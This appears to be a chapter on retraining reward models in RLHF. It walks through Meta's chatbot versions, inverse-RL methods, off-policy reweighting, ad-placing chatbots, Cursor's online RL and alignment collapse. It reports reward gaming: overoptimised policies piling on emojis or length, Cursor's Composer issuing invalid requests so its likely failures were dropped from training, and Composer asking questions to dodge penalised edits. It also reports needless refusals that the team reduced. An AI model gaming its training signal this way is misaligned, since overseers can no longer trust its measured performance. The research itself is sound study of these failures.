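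The starting point mattered because policies recovered poorly from a bad round. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers had become less varied, so further training had less room to improve them. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover. Going back to the original policy was safest, but it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds, so Wolf and colleagues think blending could catch up over more rounds or with larger reward models.

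The models were tiny by current standards, and the judge's criteria were fixed. More importantly, the judge that supplied the labels also measured success. If it had favoured long answers too much, each reward model would have learned the same bias, and the final evaluation would have counted the extra length as quality. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can bring a reward model closer to its labellers, but not whether the labellers were right. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that repeated retraining eventually reduced an unwanted bias that accompanied better answers, but also lowered quality somewhat.

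### Fifteen versions of Meta's chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's project for chatbots that play characters, tested the same idea on real users. From January 2024 to April 2025, Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model, seven before its public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. They used trained annotators' judgements as the main reward and gave the user-signal models, which had the biases already described, a supporting role.

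After each deployment, the team sampled new conversations from users and internal testers. It removed near-duplicates and capped each character at 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters wouldn't dominate. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, marked needless refusals and repetitive phrases, and rewrote poor replies. They either judged the end of an existing conversation or chatted with the character themselves and judged each turn. The team also filtered out pairs according to differences in length and emoji count, to make the reward model less likely to learn these superficial features.

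The design shared two features with the most reliable one in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Meta trained the reward models on all the batches so far, and started again from the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 when training a new version. Before replacing a version, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test that measured *engagement breadth*, or how regularly people used the chatbots, and *engagement depth*, or how much people used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both. The eleventh version, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

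Some of these gains came from new features. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test, and letting the chatbot decide when to send one was the main reason for a further 2.1% gain. But one A/B test isolated the effect of recent prompts. Starting from the same model, the team trained one policy on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from earlier versions. The first policy had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is strong evidence that fresh prompts increase engagement, but the test did not vary the age of the labels.

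### How quickly the labels went out of date

Nie and colleagues tested reward models from four dates on batches of labels from the same dates. The table gives their accuracy on conversations in which the annotators themselves chatted with the characters; guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
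| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model was practically useless on conversations recorded a month later. The newer labels were predictable to some extent, since the December model reached 67% on the December batch. But that model had trained on labels from the same batch, so its score doesn't show how well it would do in January. The November model's 54.6% on the December batch is a better guide to how a newly retrained reward model performs on the next round's conversations.

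The reward models did better on existing conversations that annotators only read, but their accuracy on these also fell sharply on later batches. The September model scored 72.5% on its own batch and between 56% and 58% on the later ones, while the December model scored 74% on the newest. Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversations change more between batches or are harder to judge. The second explanation has some support, because every reward model also scored lower on live conversations from the newest batch in its own training data. Besides the change in policy, the product gained features and the questions for annotators evolved.

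Adding new labels barely hurt the reward model's performance on old ones. The December model did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping their annotation guidelines as consistent as possible. If they had often changed what "better" meant, old and new labels would have contradicted each other.

Disagreement between annotators makes the remaining errors hard to interpret. In a separate test, three people judged each pair. Measured against one randomly chosen judgement per pair, a reward model's accuracy barely rose with training and stayed at about 59 or 60%. On pairs where all three people agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. A developer who tests each retrained model on single labels could therefore miss a real improvement.

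Fresh labels also helped correct specific faults the team noticed. The reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages, and the chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English. The team collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and added examples of such failures to the policy's training data. The share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from more than 20% to less than 5% over the 15 versions, with some temporary rises.

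### The failure of version 12

In 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts, the reward model scored version 12's reply higher than the previous version's. Successful versions had typically won between 50% and 65%. In the A/B test, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. The chatbot had also begun to use far more emojis.

A warning came before the A/B test, when version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. As with Anthropic's two reward models, a large gap between the two win rates suggests that the policy has learned the quirks of one set of data. Agreement would not rule out a problem, because both sets of labels could contain the same mistake.

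Fifteen months of human labelling did not prevent overoptimisation. User signals may have contributed to version 12's failure, since Nie and colleagues don't give the exact mix of rewards behind it and cite the failure as a reason for keeping user-signal models out of direct reinforcement learning. But annotators' preferences were the project's main reward, so training on clicks and emoji reactions can't fully explain the failure.

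In response, the team limited how far a new version could beat its predecessor on the reward model's score. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aims for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. Like the KL penalty, this rule restricts optimisation without correcting the reward model. The rule is based on a handful of releases with one clear failure, and nobody has tested whether 65% would suit another product.

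To reduce the emojis, the team changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. It then found that correcting the reward model would not have been enough. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could no longer earn a reward directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was imitating emojis in the earlier turns of the conversations used as prompts, so the team began to clean the prompts too.

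### What engagement leaves out

Meta's A/B tests are a more independent check than Wolf and colleagues' simulated judge, because the people who used the chatbots were not the annotators. But the annotators had chosen the more engaging replies, and the tests measured engagement, so both could be wrong in the same way about what is good for users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people can spend more time on a product while benefiting less from it. For the same reason, the fall in depth shows that version 12 missed its target, but not that its users were worse off.

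A seven-day test also can't show whether people later regret the time they spent or come to depend on a character. Overall engagement grew in the nine months after the launch, but Nie and colleagues say the growth was not entirely due to the new models. They didn't keep any users on a policy trained with an old reward model, so their results don't show how much the regular refits contributed.

Engagement is a poor measure of some other abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the baseline, a general-purpose Llama model. On a programming benchmark it scored 66.6%, compared with the baseline's 86.0%. People chatting with a fictional character may never notice such losses, and annotators comparing replies for engagement have little reason to penalise them.

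## Can a reward model be updated without new human judgements?

Meta paid for fresh labels for its characters over fifteen months, which few developers could afford. They can more cheaply update a reward model with existing demonstrations, labels collected for an earlier policy, or the reactions users already give to the newest one.

### Comparing demonstrations with current outputs

A developer can turn a demonstration into a comparison by pairing it with the policy's own answer to the same prompt. She trains the reward model to score the demonstration higher, trains the policy on the new scores, and then repeats the comparison with the policy's new answers.

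Direct imitation uses the same data more simply, but it trains a model to continue text that an expert wrote. In use, the model continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work in which the worst-case error of imitation grows with the square of the task's length. Only inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also produces a reward model, although *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes both imitation and IRL as ways of making a policy's behaviour resemble an expert's.

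The update comes from *maximum-entropy IRL*, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole answers. The original version keeps behaviour as random as the demonstrations allow. The version for language models keeps it close to a starting model instead. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}.$$

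Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The developer looks for the reward whose best policy would be most likely to write the demonstrations. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + r(x,y) - \log Z(x).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the reward model's parameters $\theta$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta r$ over the policy's own outputs. The direction that makes the demonstrations more probable is therefore

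$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{outputs of } \pi_r}\big[\nabla_\theta r\big].$$

The first term raises the reward of demonstrations, and the second lowers the reward of current outputs. Once the policy behaves like the experts, the two terms cancel and the updates stop.

For example, suppose experts answer the question about the crashing program with an explanation 80% of the time and with a code block otherwise, while the starting model explains 40% of the time. Both answers begin with a reward of 0. Explanations are 40 percentage points more common in the demonstrations than in the model's outputs, so a step of size 1 raises the reward for explanations by 0.4 and lowers the reward for code blocks by 0.4. The starting odds of an explanation are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Retraining multiplies them by $e^{0.8} = 2.23$, which gives odds of 1.48, or a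 60% chance.

| Updates | Reward of the explanation | Reward of the code block | How often the policy explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 73% |
| Many | 0.90 | −0.90 | 80% |

The final rewards depend on the starting model as well as the experts. If the model had explained 80% of the time from the beginning, both rewards would have stayed at zero. The rewards measure what the experts do more often than the starting model does, and many other rewards also fit the same demonstrations.

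In practice, Zeng and colleagues treat each demonstration as the chosen answer and a fresh output as the rejected one, then train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents the underlying mathematics as a contest in which the reward model widens the score gap between demonstrations and outputs while the policy narrows it.

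### What the demonstrations taught

Zeng and colleagues first tested their method on summaries. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy on 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. When the small model was trained only by direct imitation, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the large model's 24% of the time. The IRL updates raised this to 33%. The reward model's preferences also matched human labels it had not been trained on more often.

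However, the large model had already gone through RLHF, so its summaries reflected human preferences. The test shows that a reward model can recover some of those preferences from finished text, but ordinary human writing might not work as well.

The second test used a collection of example dialogues and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After two rounds, the policy's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. An earlier method, SPIN, builds the same kind of pairs but trains the policy on them without a separate reward model. Its policy scored 6.16 in the first round and 3.29 in the second.

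The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. This may be because example dialogues contain few good refusals, so the reward model mostly learned to favour answers that comply.

### Any difference can become a reward

A reward model trained this way learns whatever separates the demonstrations from the policy's outputs. If the experts write longer answers, use more headings or prefer certain phrases, the policy can earn reward by copying those habits. Training also treats the demonstration as the better answer in every pair, so the reward model learns to favour the experts' mistakes even where the policy avoided them.

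*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) limits the problem by restricting what the reward model can detect. Its method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a language model, five numbers for the mix of topics, and the length. A *discriminator* then estimates the probability $D$ that the answer is a demonstration. The discriminator is a simple logistic formula using the eight numbers, their squares and their products, so a developer can see how much each feature counts.

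PARED's reward for an answer is $\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer with an estimate of 80% earns −0.22, and one with an estimate of 20% earns −1.61. PARED keeps refitting the discriminator to the policy's latest outputs during training. If the policy matched the demonstrations perfectly, every answer would get an estimate of 50% and earn the same reward. The final discriminator is therefore not a lasting measure of quality.

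The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from humans as the paper's title suggests. It wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. The researchers used them to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each trained model's answers with those of its original version. The table shows how often the trained model won, leaving out ties.

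| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Imitation, then DPO with demonstrations as the chosen answers | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Imitation, then maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED improved on imitation for both models, but for Gemma, maximising the two quality scores worked much better, so learning from the demonstrations how to combine the features did not help. PARED avoids new human labels partly by relying on another model's judgements for two of its eight features.

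It is not entirely clear why PARED worked with Qwen. After imitation, further training with PARED moved Qwen's answers slightly away from the demonstrations on the eight features taken together, even though the judge preferred the new answers. Closer matching on those features therefore can't explain the gain. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may reflect the judge's preferences in style or length.

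### How refitting removed a length shortcut

To see what refitting contributed, the researchers also trained Qwen against a fixed discriminator. This discriminator scored longer answers higher, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word pieces), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a demonstration scored higher than a policy output in only about 8% of comparisons. The policy won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original model, far less than after imitation alone.

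With a refitted discriminator, the average output length stayed near 648 tokens. Once the outputs are longer than the demonstrations, extra length becomes a sign that the policy wrote the answer, so it lowers the reward. Removing length from the features worked about as well. Without the length feature, the policy won 83.7% of comparisons with a fixed discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one.

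The readable formula made this shortcut easy to find. Wiliński and colleagues cite concurrent work by Damani and colleagues in which a discriminator that read whole stories also exploited length and made training unstable. A discriminator that read summarised features was more stable. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, train seven reward models, one for each category of harm, on model-written refusals. They keep these models fixed while the policy trains, so any shortcut in them would remain available throughout.

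Refitting only pulls the policy back towards the demonstrations, so if the experts ramble, the policy learns to ramble too. A short list of features also limits what a policy can learn. If the demonstrations are truthful but none of the features measures truth, PARED gives no reward for truthfulness.

Even a short list can capture the wrong difference. In one test, the discriminator scored GPT-5.1's demonstrations above another model's outputs in 87.5% of comparisons. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the expert instructions and one without, the figure fell to 67.6%. Much of the original separation probably came from differences between the two models. An earlier method by Sun and van der Schaar is meant to avoid this problem by comparing a model's outputs before and after imitation training, so that both sets come from nearly the same model.

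### Reweighting old labels

A developer can reweight existing preference labels to suit a new policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes OCRM, which gives more weight to old pairs of answers that the new policy would be likely to produce. Training then prioritises accuracy on those answers, which helps when the reward model is too simple to be right about every answer.

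For a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, OCRM multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by the *importance weight*

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

If both answers in a pair have become twice as probable under the new policy, the pair gets four times the weight. The labeller's choice doesn't affect the weight because people's preference between two given texts doesn't depend on the policy. This is the same idea as inverse propensity weighting, except that the developer has both models and can calculate the probabilities exactly.

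The difficulty is that the weights can have high variance. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes multiply. If each token in two 50-token answers becomes 5% more probable, the pair's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130. If each becomes 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.006. If 10 pairs out of 1,000 have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.01, a standard formula gives an effective sample size of only about ten equally weighted pairs.

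In a toy problem with two numbers in place of text, three rounds of reweighting and retraining with the full weights brought the policy close to the best possible one, while standard training stalled. For language models, the researchers flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 130 into 1.005 and a weight of a million into 1.014. They also used a second method to limit large weights. These changes reduce the variance but remove most of the correction.

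The policies still improved. A large reward model replaced human labellers and also measured how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Chatbot answers, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 17.8% | 31.6% | 39.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 80.5% | 66.1% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 73.6% | 89.6% | 69.5% |

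When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% with standard training to 70.4% with OCRM.

The weights may have contributed little to these gains. OCRM also changes the KL penalty, which after each round keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one run per version, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but not as much as OCRM. Less flattening gave no consistent improvement.

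OCRM still needs human judgements, but it reuses existing ones. The method assumes that people labelled the original pairs, although models did so in these experiments. Reweighting also adds no information about new kinds of answer, such as the 800-word ones in the earlier example. A real dataset probably contains no such answers, even though the old policy could in theory have written one, since a language model gives every possible text some probability.

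### Refitting to simulated clicks

Deploying the new policy and recording how users react does provide information about new answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, designed such a process at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba for chatbots that place advertisements inside their answers. Advertisers bid for each click, and the chatbot decides which advertisements to mention and how. Each round has two steps:

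1. The current policy answers users' questions, and the developer refits a model that predicts clicks from the question, the answer, the user and the advertisement.
2. The policy writes five answers to each question. The developer scores them with the new reward model and uses DPO to train the policy to prefer the best answer to clearly worse ones.

The reward adds up each advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. It then subtracts 10 times the square of the number of advertisements, and 500 if the answer breaks the formatting rules. If one advertiser bids 80 with a 70% chance of a click and another bids 50 with a 40% chance, showing both earns 56 + 20 − 40 = 36 points. Showing only the first earns 56 − 10 = 46, so the policy should leave out the second.

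The language model Qwen3-4B simulated the users in these tests by generating their questions and choosing what they clicked on. On a sample of 703 advertisements, its choices matched the majority view of three human annotators 75.3% of the time.

With these users, training raised revenue from 70 to 171 units per question, compared with 107 for the best rival method. The policy also showed fewer advertisements, 2.4 per answer instead of 4.4. Revenue reached 223 when the researchers rewarded simulated clicks directly instead of predicted ones, so errors in the click predictor had lowered revenue. Training the predictor on half as much data reduced revenue from 171 to 130.

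Both the predictor and the policy improved from round to round. But the ablation tests don't include a predictor that stayed fixed after the first round, so they can't show how much of the gain came from refitting.

Even a perfect click predictor would leave the quality of the answer largely unmeasured, because the reward penalises clutter but doesn't check whether the answer is correct or useful. Some of the trained model's answers contained stray remarks about how to insert the advertisement, and the researchers removed these remarks from their printed examples. The simulated users' instructions also made them more likely to click on an advertisement that blended into the answer. Real people might often click on such advertisements because the product was relevant or because they hadn't recognised the advertising.

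### Cursor's training on real users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on the reactions of real users and leaves out the separate reward model. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company turns these reactions into rewards. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

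$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The policy therefore learns to show nothing when the chance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, which matters because programmers may accept short, obvious completions more readily than useful long ones.

The algorithm that trains Cursor's Tab makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. Tab has no learned reward model that could become outdated, but its records go out of date because the algorithm's basic calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the current policy. Cursor therefore deploys a new version and collects its data within 1.5 to 2 hours. Such short cycles are possible because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

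The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and users mainly saw fewer suggestions that they didn't want.

Pressing Tab is a better signal than giving a heart because it is the normal way to use the suggestion, so the action propensity of satisfied users is probably high. It isn't 100%, since a programmer may read a good suggestion and type her own version. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. It would count a programmer who thinks about a good suggestion for more than ten seconds as disliking it.

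*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor could release a new version every five hours, after checking it on a set of standard tests. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are also user reactions and may overlap with the reward used in training.

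Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved the requests it issues to read a file or run a command, which must be correctly formatted. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid requests, so Composer learned to issue invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. This is an extreme form of selection bias, because Composer controlled which of its failures entered the data. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures.

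In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Meta's heart-trained chatbots, by contrast, had asked fewer questions. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

Cursor argues that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users want their work done, and that each trick serves as a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice, but less reassuring for hidden bugs in code that they accept and keep.

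### Which biases each method can correct

All three methods address distribution shift. Fresh reactions provide data on whatever the new policy writes, while reweighting helps only if the old data contains answers similar to the new policy's. Demonstrations can include good answers that the policy has never given, although the policy still has to learn to produce them.

Demonstrations can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests if the experts refuse them. Training on users' complaints would teach it to comply with such requests, whether the complaints are old or new. Reweighting preference labels does not remove tastes that the labellers shared.

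None of the methods alone can separate satisfaction from the tendency to react. In the copying example, if a new policy writes more code blocks, a fresh log will contain more of them, but readers will still copy 30% of them and only 8% of the better explanations. Reweighting an old log doesn't change these rates either, because the weight depends only on the answer, not on whether a reader copied it.

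Demonstrations avoid this problem only if the developer chooses them without looking at users' reactions. Because expert answers are expensive, a developer might instead use answers that users copied. If users had seen the code block and the explanation equally often, 79% of those "demonstrations" would be code blocks. A reward model trained to favour them over outputs from a more balanced policy would learn to prefer code, even though its training data contains no copy rates.

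## When does repeated updating make the errors worse?

If a developer trains a policy to imitate the answers that users copied, the bias grows with every round. Suppose the policy starts by giving the code block and the explanation equally often, and after each round the developer retrains it to match the mix of copied answers. Users copy code blocks 3.75 times as often as explanations, so each round multiplies the odds of a code block by 3.75.

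| Rounds of retraining | Answers that are code blocks | Copy rate | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19% | 70% |
| 1 | 79% | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 93% | 29% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 30% | 60% |

The error grows even though users behave the same way throughout, because each policy determines which answers appear in the next log. After three rounds, only one answer in fifty is an explanation, so the developer has little data left that could reveal the mistake.

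Fresh labels can break this cycle, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where the reward models improved over four rounds. But under some conditions retraining fails even when every label is correct.

### The policy chooses the reward model's training data

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes repeated RLHF as a game between a leader and a follower. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, because the developer refits the reward model to labels on the policy's outputs.

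Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters and $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. The refitted reward model $\phi^*(\theta)$ depends on the policy, so a change in the policy affects the final score $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

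The usual term is the effect on the score of changing the outputs while the reward model stays the same. The steering term is the effect the new outputs have on the score by changing the reward model. Standard training algorithms calculate only the usual term.

Leaving out the steering term matters when the reward model overrates some outputs. The policy shifts towards these outputs before the developer labels them and corrects their scores. By then it is producing many of them, and the next round of training moves it towards others that the reward model still overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*.

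Repeated updating is most likely to make the errors worse when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. Suppose answers improve up to 300 words and get worse beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. After training on answers of 100 to 200 words, it gives higher scores to longer answers, and the policy moves to 600 words. When the reward model is retrained on answers of around 600 words, it gives higher scores to shorter ones, and the policy moves to 50. The policy never settles at 300 words, even though all the labels were correct.

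Gauthier and colleagues simulated a similar problem in which each output was ten numbers and true quality peaked at one point. They retrained a small neural network on correct quality scores over 4,000 rounds, using the 50 most recent examples each time. The policy first approached the best output and then drifted away. This drift largely disappeared with a larger network, which had 256 units per layer instead of 32. Keeping the last 500 examples didn't reliably help the small network, but keeping every example did, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that labels from all rounds worked best.

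Retraining therefore risks collapse only with particular designs. But these simulations used unbiased labels, and neither a larger reward model nor a complete record can correct biased labels.

### Taking the next refit into account

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds an approximation of the steering term to the policy's reward. In its simplest form, an answer earns

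$$r(x,y) - \gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

Here $U$ is the true quality and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how far a small training step on this answer would move the answer's own score. The correction lowers the rewards of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. Suppose the reward model gives 8 points to an answer worth 3 and 6 points to an answer worth 7. If $\gamma$ times the last factor is 0.5 for both, the corrected rewards are 5.5 and 6.5, so the better answer now gets the higher reward.

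A developer who knew $U$ would have little need for a reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the error from how scores changed in the last refit. If the refit lowered an answer's score from 8 to 7, the reward model probably overrated that answer and may still do so, so the policy loses points for giving it.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers and learned to imitate the one with the highest reward. A frozen copy of the original Llama supplied the preferences for retraining the reward model. Another language model then compared the finished policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

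| Comparison with standard repeated RLHF | FPO wins | FPO losses | Ties | FPO win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the frozen model's scores | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| FPO using the estimated error | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The second row is the relevant one for a developer who doesn't know the true scores, and its advantage is small. The first result may have little to do with steering. The frozen Llama scored each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer, so the correction pulled the policy towards text its starting model was likely to write. A stronger KL penalty might have done the same. The comparison also left out the original model, so it doesn't show whether standard training had made the answers worse.

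### Nightly training for up to a year

Errors can also build up over a longer period even when no reward model is being updated. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work on 30 tasks a day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. There were 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. The loop updates the policy directly, and the judge stays the same from night to night except when the model judges itself.

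Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The first experiment compared several judges, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model that scored about 13 out of 100 before training.

| Who accepted the attempts | Average test score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| The simulated user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
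| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

Self-judging helped at first, both with and without the user's words. Runs without them averaged 55 on day 7 and runs with them averaged 45, but all had declined by day 14. In a separate year-long test, five models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and finished the year at 5, while a run that learned from true outcomes finished at 61. Three other ways of adding and updating the trainable parameters didn't prevent the decline.

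The stated verdict performed unevenly because it accepted very few attempts. Each run learned from at most seven attempts in two weeks, none of them failures. Three runs still reached between 54 and 61, while two hardly improved. So few examples could be enough because the models mainly needed to learn to complete the purchase. Before training, they bought something on 19% of test tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they did so on 99%, although the purchases matched the requests no better than before.

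### When the judge mistakes thanks for success

Kongsilp also built a separate judge, a frozen language model that reads the user's request and reaction but never sees the result. Training the policy doesn't change the judge, so any drift must come from the attempts the judge accepts. The first version of the judge learned from the *WildReward* team's satisfaction labels. When simulated users reacted plainly, runs with this version averaged 39.7 on day 14 and didn't show the decline seen with self-judging.

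The next experiment used simulated users who could be vague or polite about failure. Politeness is a known bias in human feedback. A second version of the reader, trained on a larger model's labels, treated some warm farewells after failed purchases as full approval. In three of its five runs, learning from one to three such farewells was enough to drop the score to between 0 and 3 after the first night. The other two runs ended at 55 and 57.

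The failed runs never recovered, and the design of the simulated users helps to explain why. When the model buys nothing, a user politely gives up half the time, or about 15 times a day. On recorded reactions, the reader misclassified about 16% of give-ups and polite complaints as success. A collapsed model would therefore train on about two failures a day labelled as successes, and on almost no real successes. The reader's error rate on each kind of reaction can stay constant while the training data gets worse, because a failing policy produces more of the reactions that the reader misclassifies. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of the accepted attempts were failures.

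Kongsilp then built a third version that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. This reduced the misreadings from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, compared with 63 for training on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning, on the first night, from a single reaction in which the user politely gave up. The test somewhat favoured the new version, because its labelling instructions included an example almost identical to the farewell that the previous version had misread.

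Even the four good runs fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. The strict reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when attempts were selected by their true outcome. It produced fewer false positives but more false negatives, missing nearly nine in ten of the model's successes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline. An experiment that limited training on true outcomes to two lessons a day could test this.

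### When users cannot see the failure

A better reader can't help if the user is mistaken. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the model had to change bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customers couldn't see. Customers sincerely thanked it for tasks it had not completed. The third reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but the model had failed in 80% of the conversations that reader accepted.

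After 30 days of training on reactions, the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its overall result, to 13%. About three quarters of the correct lessons in that training came from airline tasks, so the model may have specialised in them at the expense of others. The difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance, since there were only three runs for each training signal. The clearest difference was on airline tasks, where the models trained on true outcomes all reached 35% and those trained on reactions averaged 2%.

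Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a higher share of failures among their accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, or −0.61 without the runs that used true outcomes. However, a collapsed model can only produce failures, so the correlation partly reflects collapse raising the share of failures, rather than the failures causing collapse.

The first night is better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from at least one failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never accepted an attempt.

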